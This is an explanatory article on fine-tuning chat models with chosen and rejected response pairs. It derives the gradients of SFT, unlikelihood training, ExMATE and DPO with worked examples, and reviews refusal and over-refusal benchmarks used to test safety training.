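# Contrastive-gradient fine-tuning of chat models with chosen and rejected responses

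## Supervised fine-tuning, response pairs and how models are tested

Contrastive-gradient fine-tuning adjusts a chat model using pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, the developer prefers one response, called the chosen response (written y+), to the other, called the rejected response (y−). Each training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected response less probable. For example, suppose a user asks for a text message that will trick his grandmother into revealing her bank password. The chosen response declines and offers to help warn her about such scams, while the rejected response is a persuasive message, ready to send.

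The developer also wants much of the model's other behavior to stay the same. The model should still help write a message telling the grandmother never to share her password, even though that request uses many of the same words as the harmful one. It should keep to a word limit when the user sets one, and its arithmetic and general knowledge should not get worse. Preserving all this takes effort because the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, usually billions of them) produce the answer to every prompt, so a change that corrects one answer can alter others.

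### From next tokens to the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a vocabulary of only three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model writes a response by drawing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and computing the next distribution.

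The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and y<sub>t</sub> is its token at position t. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a less likely response has a more negative log-probability.

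Length distorts the comparison. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5, well below that of the three-token response, although the model assigns each of its tokens a much higher probability. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, therefore divide each sum by the number of tokens before comparing two completions of one prompt. Some training objectives omit this correction.

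### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only one good response per prompt. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as the negative log-probability of the responses in the data set:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. A gradient step, θ ← θ − η∇L, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and Chopra used a rate of 0.00002.

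At a single position, the derivative of the target token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the target's current probability. With respect to any other token's logit, the derivative is minus that token's probability. In the three-token example, with the second token as the target, the derivatives are about −0.67, +0.76 and −0.09. Adding these numbers directly to the logits would raise the target's probability from 0.24 to 0.55 and lower the first token's from 0.67 to 0.36. Real training changes the logits only through the shared parameters, so the probabilities won't move by exactly these amounts. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* separates the same gradient into an attractive component, which raises the correct logit, and a repulsive one, which lowers the incorrect ones.

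Ordinary SFT therefore already pushes some tokens down in proportion to their probability at each position, even though nobody has marked them as bad. SFT on the polite refusal makes the answer to the grandmother prompt less likely to open with "Hi Gran". But it provides no direct signal about what should follow that opening, which never occurs in the training data. A rejected response puts the whole unwanted text into the training data.

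The effects of SFT on the rest of the model are harder to see. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, each on a single task: logical inference, arithmetic word problems, refusals of harmful requests, or tool calls. The model's internal activations hardly changed direction, and their cosine similarity to the originals stayed at or above 0.96 throughout. He then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. In a late layer, the similarity of these features fell to 0.71 after 2,000 refusal examples and to 0.56 after 2,000 inference examples, and some of the features that changed had no obvious connection to the task. These results are a reason to test for side effects, but they do not prove damage. The autoencoder had learned its features from the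 model before fine-tuning, so part of the drop may reflect a poorer fit between the autoencoder and the fine-tuned model. The experiment also covered only one model of a billion parameters, and the similarity figures do not measure the quality of its answers.

### What makes a model a chat model

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into a chat model with a fixed format and further training.

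The chat template wraps each message in markers that show whether the system, the user or the assistant is speaking. It ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the most natural continuation is a reply. In SFT on chats, developers commonly compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens. The template also affects testing, because a model trained with one template may behave differently with another or with none.

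The further training begins with instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions paired with good responses, often written by people. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also helps models handle instructions outside the tuning set. Developers can teach refusals with the same loss by pairing harmful prompts with safe responses. *CLEAR* (2026), for instance, trains a small add-on safety module on unsafe prompts only. Its target responses include plain refusals, redirection to something harmless, and general safety guidance.

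### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. As Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual pipeline, it starts from a model that has been through SFT, which generates pairs of answers for people to compare. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give a higher score to the answer that people preferred. The chat model then writes new answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. The reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, so the objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A frozen copy, the reference model, supplies the point of comparison. The penalty is proportional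 to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new model's own responses of the gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model. The divergence is zero when each response has the same probability under both models.

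Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same objective, trains the chat model directly on stored response pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's.

### What the literature calls it

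"Contrastive gradient" describes the two-sided update, but no paper appears to use it as the name of its own method for fine-tuning on response pairs. Such methods are usually called preference optimisation. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls them margin-based because they use the margin, the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) groups DPO with an earlier method, sequence likelihood calibration, as contrastive post-training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) calls DPO and the related method IPO "contrastive approaches", and D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues use the term contrastive alignment objectives. "Negative gradient" refers to the half of the update that lowers a response's probability.

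Some names belong to particular algorithms. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train on whole sequences without costly human labels. The method shares its abbreviation, CPO, with a separate method by Xu and colleagues. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampling technique from statistics to find rejected responses that the current model has trouble distinguishing from good ones.

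The exact phrase does occur, with other meanings:

- In interpretability, *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) credits Yin and Neubig with using contrastive gradients to explain why a model produced one token and not another. After "Amanda was respected by some", the word "some" accounts for the choice of "waitresses" over "waitress".
- In activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its parameters alone, Dixon and colleagues take the gradient of a difference between two completions' log-probabilities. They use it to find the examples that best express a concept. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, in *GrAInS*, also call their steering method contrastive and gradient-based.
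- In reinforcement learning, *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) has a proposition titled "Contrastive Gradient Form". It concerns the gradient of a single token's log-probability, which equals the gradient of that token's logit minus an average over the tokens still allowed. That is the push and pull inside softmax, with no rejected response anywhere.

Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar inputs similar internal representations. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) points out that the methods here instead reshape the distribution of the model's outputs.

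### How developers test the result

The most direct measure of safety training is the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer. Measuring it requires a criterion for what counts as declining. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" is quick, but it wrongly counts answers that apologise and then give the instructions anyway, and it misses the safe redirections that *CLEAR* trains for. A second language model can judge each answer instead, but such judges differ from one another. When Dixon and colleagues scored text from the small model Gemma-2-2B for toxicity, a language-model judge labelled 10.7 per cent of the continuations toxic on one set of prompts, while a purpose-built classifier labelled 3.3 per cent toxic. Refusal rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

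A model that refuses every request scores 100 per cent on a test of harmful prompts, so such a test cannot detect over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusal rates for toxic prompts and for prompts that only look toxic, and found that the two moved together. A higher refusal rate on toxic prompts may therefore mean only that the model has become more likely to refuse any prompt. Two public test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure how often a model refuses prompts that only look toxic. The other benchmarks in the table test abilities that fine-tuning should preserve.

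| Benchmark | What it contains | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording (how to kill a Python process, for example) and 200 harmful counterparts | Refusals of the harmless prompts, with the harmful ones as a check | Long conversations and less obvious wording; the set is small and hand-written |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 harmless prompts that a language model rewrote from toxic ones, with a harder subset of about 1,000 | Over-refusal across many topics | Natural phrasing; reasonable people may disagree about some borderline prompts |
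| IFEval | About 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas | Whether the response obeys them | Whether the response is true, useful or well written |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | Knowledge, and some reasoning | Writing an answer, and behaviour in a chat |
| GSM8K | About 8,500 arithmetic word problems at primary-school level, for training and testing | Whether the final number is right | Harder mathematics, and differences between strong models, which nearly all score close to the top |
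| HellaSwag | Short descriptions of everyday situations, each with four possible endings | Whether the model prefers the sensible ending | Instruction-following, refusals and open-ended writing |

HellaSwag scores are the easiest of these to read too much into. The usual scoring compares the log-probabilities of the four endings, so the model writes nothing, and a pretrained model that was not trained on a chat template can do well. Fine-tuning could ruin a model's ability to follow requests without changing this score. Evaluators often score MMLU similarly, by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, so a model that would refuse a chemistry question in conversation can still be marked correct on it. IFEval and GSM8K require a written response, but a GSM8K score can fall either because the model's arithmetic got worse or because a change of format prevents the scoring program from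 finding the final number.

XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so a model whose true refusal rate is 10 per cent could by chance score anywhere from about 6 to about 14 per cent. A gap of two points between training methods is therefore weak evidence that the methods differ.

A general-ability test can reveal damage that a behavioural score does not measure. In the toxicity experiments of Dixon and colleagues, one steering method reduced the small model Llama-3.2-3B's share of toxic continuations from 26.8 to 17.7 per cent. Its text remained almost as fluent by their measure, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.2 to 27.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

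## The contrastive gradient defined

A contrastive-gradient step moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; a\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \;+\; c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_r)$$

The first gradient points towards parameters that make the chosen response more probable, and the coefficient a scales it. The second does the same for the rejected response, with coefficient b, and the minus sign reverses its direction. Both coefficients are non-negative. The optional third term is an ordinary SFT gradient on retain data, such as an arithmetic problem x<sub>r</sub> with a worked answer y<sub>r</sub>. Developers mix in this data so that the model keeps abilities that the pairs do not exercise. SFT on the chosen responses alone has a = 1 and b = 0.

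The formula describes an update, not a loss. Objectives that look quite different can take this form once differentiated, and they then differ mostly in how they set a and b. The coefficients may be constants, or they may depend on the model's current probabilities, in which case a pair can have a strong effect early in training and hardly any later. DPO, for instance, multiplies both gradients by the same number, which shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. An objective that averages log-probabilities over tokens in effect divides a by the length of the chosen response and b by the length of the rejected one. A short refusal paired with a long harmful answer therefore gets the larger coefficient, even if the objective weights the two averages equally.

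Contrastive-learning losses, such as the one *CARFT* (2025) applies to embeddings of a model's reasoning, do not fit this form because they have no term that directly lowers the probability of a text. Activation steering and contrastive decoding do not fit it either, because they do not update the model's parameters. Contrastive decoding picks each token by comparing the log-probabilities of a stronger and a weaker model.

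### The gradient at the logits

Suppose for the moment that a model chose among whole responses, with one freely adjustable logit for each. The derivatives given earlier for tokens then hold for responses too:

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=k] - p_i$$

The symbol **1**[i = k] equals one when i is k and zero otherwise. Written for all the logits at once, the gradient is e<sub>k</sub> − p, where p is the vector of probabilities and e<sub>k</sub> is a one-hot vector, with a one in place k and zeros elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the same expression with the sign reversed, because they differentiate the loss. Putting it into both halves of the contrastive update gives

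$$a(e_+ - p) - b(e_- - p) = a\,e_+ - b\,e_- - (a-b)\,p$$

When a = b, the probability terms cancel, so the chosen response's logit rises, the rejected response's logit falls by the same amount, and no other logit changes. When a and b differ, a residual of −(a − b)p remains. It changes the logit of every response, including those that appear in no pair, in proportion to that response's probability. The residual lowers the logits when a is larger and raises them when b is larger. Raising them favours the responses the model was already most likely to write.

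A small example shows the difference. The chosen response has a probability of 0.10, the rejected one has 0.20, and a single logit represents everything else, with a probability of 0.70. Under SFT, one step of size 1, which is far larger than a real training step, changes the three logits by +0.9, −0.2 and −0.7. Multiplying each probability by e raised to its logit's change gives 0.246, 0.164 and 0.348, which are then divided by their total of 0.757 so that they sum to one.

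| Update | a | b | Logit changes (chosen, rejected, other) | Chosen | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | – | – | – | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| SFT | 1 | 0 | +0.9, −0.2, −0.7 | 0.325 | 0.216 | 0.459 |
| Equal contrast | 1 | 1 | +1.0, −1.0, 0 | 0.260 | 0.070 | 0.670 |
| Negative gradient alone | 0 | 1 | +0.1, −0.8, +0.7 | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.876 |

SFT makes the rejected response slightly more probable. Its logit falls, but the logit of "other" falls further, so some of the probability lost by "other" goes to the rejected response. Training on good demonstrations can therefore leave a specific bad answer as likely as before, or slightly more likely.

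The equal contrast cuts the rejected response to about a third of its former probability. The chosen response gains less than under SFT because "other" loses very little probability, falling from 0.70 to 0.67. The logit of "other" does not change, but its probability falls because the probabilities must sum to one. If "other" consisted of a thousand separate responses, the probability of each would shrink by the same factor and their ranking would not change. Equal coefficients therefore appeal to a developer who wants to correct one behaviour and leave the rest alone, at least in a model whose logits move independently.

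With the negative gradient alone, the probability of the chosen response falls from 0.10 to 0.069, because its logit rises a little but the logit of "other" rises much more. The margin widens under all three updates, so a developer who tracked only the margin would miss this drop. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's starts at 0.5 and rises to 1.5 after SFT, 3.7 after the equal contrast and 1.2 after the negative gradient alone.

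### Where the removed probability goes

Ren and Sutherland call the pattern in the table's last row the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that a negative gradient always lowers the probability of the rejected option and always raises that of the most probable alternative. The effect on the remaining options depends on the distribution. If all options are equally probable, the alternatives share the gain equally. If one alternative dominates, it gets almost all of the gain, and the others lose probability along with the rejected option. In the example, the chosen response loses probability when "other" is a single response at 0.70. If "other" is instead split into 70 responses of 0.01 each, the same step raises the chosen response from 0.10 to 0.12, because it is now the most probable alternative.

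The effect is worse when the rejected response is already unlikely. If the rejected response has a probability of 0.001, the chosen response 0.10 and "other" the remaining 0.899, one step of the negative gradient cuts the chosen response to 0.048 while removing less than 0.001 from the rejected one. *SPS* (2026) describes the same mechanism in the reinforcement learning of language models. Pushing down a token of negligible probability hardly changes that token's probability, but it increases the softmax denominator and so reduces the probability of nearly every token. These conditions are common in fine-tuning because a trained model usually puts most of its next-token probability on a few candidates out of a very large vocabulary.

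A chat model has logits for tokens, not for whole responses, so the cancellation is guaranteed only where the chosen and rejected responses follow the same text. For the request for a message that will trick the user's grandmother, both responses follow the same text at the first position of the reply, so the model has only one distribution there. If the refusal begins with "I" and the scam message with "Hi", equal coefficients raise the logit of "I", lower that of "Hi", and leave the other logits unchanged. If both responses began with the same token, the two gradients would cancel completely there.

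From the second position on, the contexts differ. The refusal has no token that follows "Hi", so the negative gradient acts alone there. Suppose the rejected message continues with "Gran" and the model's next most probable word is "Grandma". The step then makes "Grandma" more probable after "Hi", which the developer did not intend. The model may still write fewer scam messages overall, because "Hi" itself has become a less likely opening. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a single prediction under a negative gradient alone, and they expect full responses with both gradients to behave in more complicated ways.

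The chosen and rejected halves of the gradient can also differ in size even when their coefficients are equal. At a chosen token that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.95, the gradient on that token's own logit is only 0.05, while at a rejected token with a probability of 0.01, it is 0.99. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes instability in DPO to such pairs. DPO's shared weight is small once the model separates the two responses well, but the paper argues that it often does not shrink enough when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one the model was already unlikely to produce. The rejected half of the gradient then remains disproportionately large and noisy.

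### Why plain gradient ascent has no floor

The most direct way to discourage a response is to increase its SFT loss, which is called gradient ascent. In the general form this is a = 0 and b = 1, the last row of the table. However, the loss has no maximum. Lowering a response's probability from 0.2 to 0.002 takes its log-probability from −1.6 to −6.2, and lowering the probability again to 0.00002 takes the log-probability to −10.8. Each hundredfold reduction improves the objective by 4.6, although the second makes almost no difference to what the model writes.

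The push also does not weaken as the rejected response becomes less likely. The change to the rejected logit is −(1 − p), which approaches −1 as p approaches zero. In the three-response example, two more steps of the negative gradient lower the probability of the rejected response to 0.0015 and that of the chosen response to 0.014.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the problem more generally. Gradient descent minimises a well-defined loss and has established convergence guarantees, whereas many ascent methods simply reverse the sign of the learning rate. The paper finds negative gradients throughout language-model fine-tuning, including in machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular data. Adding the chosen response with its own constant coefficient does not solve the problem. The chosen response's log-probability cannot exceed zero, but the objective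 can still improve without limit as the rejected response's log-probability falls, so something has to reduce b or stop the training.

### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training reduces b automatically. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed it to stop language models from repeating themselves. Instead of increasing −log p for an unwanted token, it decreases −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This loss does have a minimum, since it reaches zero when p does. Its gradient is

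$$\nabla_\theta\left[-\log(1-p)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1-p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

so b = p/(1 − p), the odds of the unwanted token. The coefficient is about 0.01 when p is 0.01, 0.25 when p is 0.2, 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9. A coefficient that grows without limit as p approaches one looks dangerous, but it multiplies a gradient that contains the factor 1 − p. The resulting change to the unwanted token's logit is just −p, which can never exceed 1 in size. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on text that the model has almost stopped producing. Unlikelihood training pushes hardest on text that the model is about to produce.

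The full objective adds the ordinary likelihood of the correct token and gives the unlikelihood term a weight α, so a = 1 and b = αp/(1 − p). The residual on the other tokens changes sign when a = b, at p = 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the other tokens' logits fall when the unwanted token's probability is below 0.5 and rise when it is above 0.5. In the three-response example, b is 0.25, and one step gives probabilities of 0.315 for the chosen response, 0.168 for the rejected one and 0.517 for the rest. The chosen response ends almost as probable as under SFT, while the rejected one now falls, although much less than under the equal contrast.

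This formula suits single tokens. A long response has a tiny total probability even when every token is likely, so an unlikelihood loss on the whole response would have a coefficient close to zero. Welleck and colleagues therefore apply the loss to each token separately.

They tested it on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. In the first stage, the unwanted tokens at each position were those already in the preceding text, except the correct next token. In the second, the model wrote 100-word continuations and was penalised for words that formed repeated sequences. This stage lasted 1,500 updates, about half of which used the original training loss. When the model always chose its most probable next word, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2 per cent to 28.3 per cent after the first stage and to 5.8 per cent after both, compared with 0.6 per cent in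 human text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's continuations to the original's in 41 of 50 comparisons, with both models using beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once.

The trade-off is clearer in a second experiment, in which Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, with the sequence-level version. Repetition fell from 50.6 to 4.2 per cent, and perplexity improved from 20.8 to 18.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles improved perplexity further, to 15.8, but hardly reduced repetition. The negative gradient thus limited the improvement in prediction, although the two runs also differed in batch size.

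In a control experiment, penalising a random tenth of the generated words reduced repetition from 42.9 to 25.3 per cent, while penalising the repeated words reduced it to 13.0 per cent. Identifying the bad words clearly helps, but some of the improvement came without it. Repetition is also unusually easy to target because a program can find every instance, whereas a harmful answer consists mostly of words that the model must still be able to produce elsewhere.

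### Comparing DPO, unlikelihood training and ExMATE

Tuan and Wang's *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* sets unlikelihood training beside DPO and a third method, ExMATE (exponential maximizing average treatment effect). If ℓ+ and ℓ− are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the ExMATE loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{ExMATE}} = -\ell^+ + \beta\, e^{\ell^-}$$

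Here β is a weight the developer sets, and e raised to ℓ− is the geometric mean of the rejected tokens' probabilities. Differentiating the second term brings that mean out as a factor, so b is β times a number between zero and one. As with the unlikelihood coefficient, b shrinks as the rejected response becomes improbable, but unlike that coefficient, b never exceeds β.

The table uses the general form to compare the methods. Here p is the probability of the rejected token, except under ExMATE, which uses the average instead. Each method has its own β. The coefficients omit the common length factor.

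| Method | a | b | When the residual on other tokens vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | w | w (the same weight) | Always, where the two contexts match |
| Unlikelihood training | 1 | βp/(1 − p) | At p = 1/(1 + β) |
| ExMATE | 1 | βp | At p = 1/β |

Tuan and Wang obtain these results by assuming that the model's next-token distribution is nearly the same after the chosen text as after the rejected text. Under this assumption, where the two responses use different tokens, all three methods raise the probability of the chosen token and lower that of the rejected one. DPO only moves probability from the rejected token to the chosen one, and it stops raising the probability of the chosen response once that of the rejected response is near zero. Unlikelihood training and ExMATE continue to raise the chosen token's probability until it reaches one, taking probability from other tokens if the rejected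 token has none left.

The three methods differ most at tokens that the two responses share, which include much of their ordinary grammar. For a shared token with a probability of 0.9 and β = 1, unlikelihood training gives a = 1 and b = 9, so the net change to the token's logit is −0.8. The model becomes less likely to write a word that the chosen response needs. Tuan and Wang consider such updates one reason why unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language, and they recommend the method for pairs with little wording in common. With the same settings, ExMATE raises the token's logit very slightly.

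Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. It warns that unlikelihood training's push on the chosen token grows without bound as the rejected token's probability p approaches one. The push contains the factor βp/(1 − p), but this multiplies the chosen token's own probability, which is at most 1 − p when both tokens belong to one distribution, so the product never exceeds β. The paper also concludes that DPO lowers the probability of shared tokens whenever the chosen response is already more probable than the rejected one. This conclusion relies on treating the gradients of the two probabilities as equal while dividing them by different probabilities. If the next-token distributions are the same, the gradients of the shared token's log-probability are also the same, and DPO's equal coefficients cancel them regardless of which response is more probable overall. Ren and Sutherland likewise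 note that the two pressures cancel in identical contexts. DPO can still lower the probability of both responses in practice, but the cause must lie where the contexts differ or in the parameters they share.

The experiments fit the cancellation argument. Tuan and Wang first fine-tuned small T5 models on CausalDialogue, a data set whose paired examples have the same response but slightly different preceding conversations. The two halves of an equal contrast are therefore almost identical, and DPO learned nothing useful. ExMATE improved both perplexity on the correct pairs and agility, which the paper defines as the probability of the good example minus that of the bad one. Unlikelihood training improved agility but worsened perplexity.

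They then used pairs of responses to the same prompt from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with the one people preferred marked as chosen. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO produced the largest gain in agility but much worse perplexity on the chosen responses. ExMATE had the best perplexity and only slightly higher agility than the remaining methods. Increasing ExMATE's β raised agility and lowered the chosen responses' probability, as expected from a larger b. Agility is an awkward measure because a few short, predictable responses can dominate the average. It subtracts the raw probabilities of whole responses, which are products of many small numbers (on CausalDialogue the differences were below 10<sup>−26</sup> before fine-tuning).

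Comparisons of the generated answers are easier to interpret. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred ExMATE to DPO by 47 to 40 per cent, but when DPO followed a round of SFT, it preferred DPO by 36 to 32 per cent. ExMATE followed by DPO did best, beating SFT followed by DPO by 56 to 38 per cent. Human annotators agreed closely with GPT-4 on the same task. This suggests that a mild negative gradient in the first stage of fine-tuning can help the next stage, though the comparison covers only one data set and one model size.

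## How DPO and RLHF weight the same gradients

DPO and RLHF begin with the same goal, a high reward r(x, y) with a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. RLHF approaches the maximum of this objective gradually, while DPO uses a formula for the model at the maximum.

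### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's responses, so both terms fit inside one expectation. For each prompt, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the objective into a form equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

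$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) normalizes the probabilities to sum to one and does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

The optimal model multiplies each reference probability by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.10, the scam message 0.20 and everything else 0.70, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.260, 0.070 and 0.670. One step of the equal contrast gave the same numbers earlier, because adding 1 to a logit also multiplies the probability by e before rescaling. With β = 0.1, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is weaker, and the refusal's probability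 rises to 0.9997.

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is thus β times its log-ratio to the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Nobody can compute this last term exactly for a language model, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences makes the computation unnecessary. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring y+ to y− depends only on the difference between their rewards:

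$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 50 per cent when the two responses have equal rewards and 88 per cent when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any such term to every reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model.

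What remains is a difference of two log-ratios. With the model in training in place of π*, call it h:

$$h = d(y^+) - d(y^-), \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

The loss is the negative log-probability of the preference that the annotator actually expressed. Its derivative with respect to h is −βσ(−βh), and the reference probabilities are constants, so a gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

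$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

This is the contrastive gradient with a = b = βσ(−βh).

### What the fading weight achieves

Training starts from the reference model, so h is zero for every pair and every pair has the same weight. The weights then separate. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, they are:

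| h | σ(−βh) | a = b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |

A value of 20 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e<sup>20</sup>, or nearly 500 million. Small changes per token can produce a value this large because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If each response has 100 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of every chosen token by about 10 per cent and lower that of every rejected token by about 10 per cent.

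With a larger β, the coefficient starts higher and falls faster as h grows. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5, which gives a coefficient of 0.25 at h = 0, five times that of the default. At h = 5, both settings give a coefficient of about 0.038. By h = 20, the coefficient for β = 0.5 has fallen to about 0.00002.

The fading weight addresses the main defect of gradient ascent, which keeps pushing down a rejected response at full strength after the model has stopped producing it. Rafailov and colleagues also tried the update without the weight, raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. They call this baseline "unlikelihood", but it lacks the bounded loss of Welleck and colleagues. When asked to summarise a forum post, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit. Rafailov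 and colleagues left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its answers were mostly meaningless.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as imposing the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference model. In the gradient, the reference probabilities appear only inside h, so they can change the size of an update but not its direction. Removing the weight therefore removes all of the reference model's influence.

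Because h depends only on a difference, it can rise by the same amount whether the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one falls more steeply than the chosen one. If the refusal again starts at a probability of 0.10 and the scam message at 0.20, training that takes them to 0.50 and 0.10 gives an h of log 10, or about 2.3. Training that takes them to 0.05 and 0.01 gives the same h. DPO assigns the same loss to both models, although one refuses half the time and the other one time in twenty. The loss can therefore fall during likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely as the margin grows.

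The weight also never reaches zero. If many annotators judged the same pair and 88 per cent preferred one response, their disagreement would give the average loss a minimum at βh = 2. With only one verdict per pair, as is usual in preference data sets, the loss keeps falling as h grows, and only the slowing of the updates or the end of training limits that growth.

If an annotator marked the worse response as chosen and the model still favors the better one, h is negative and the mislabeled pair gets a large weight, just as a hard but correctly labeled pair would.

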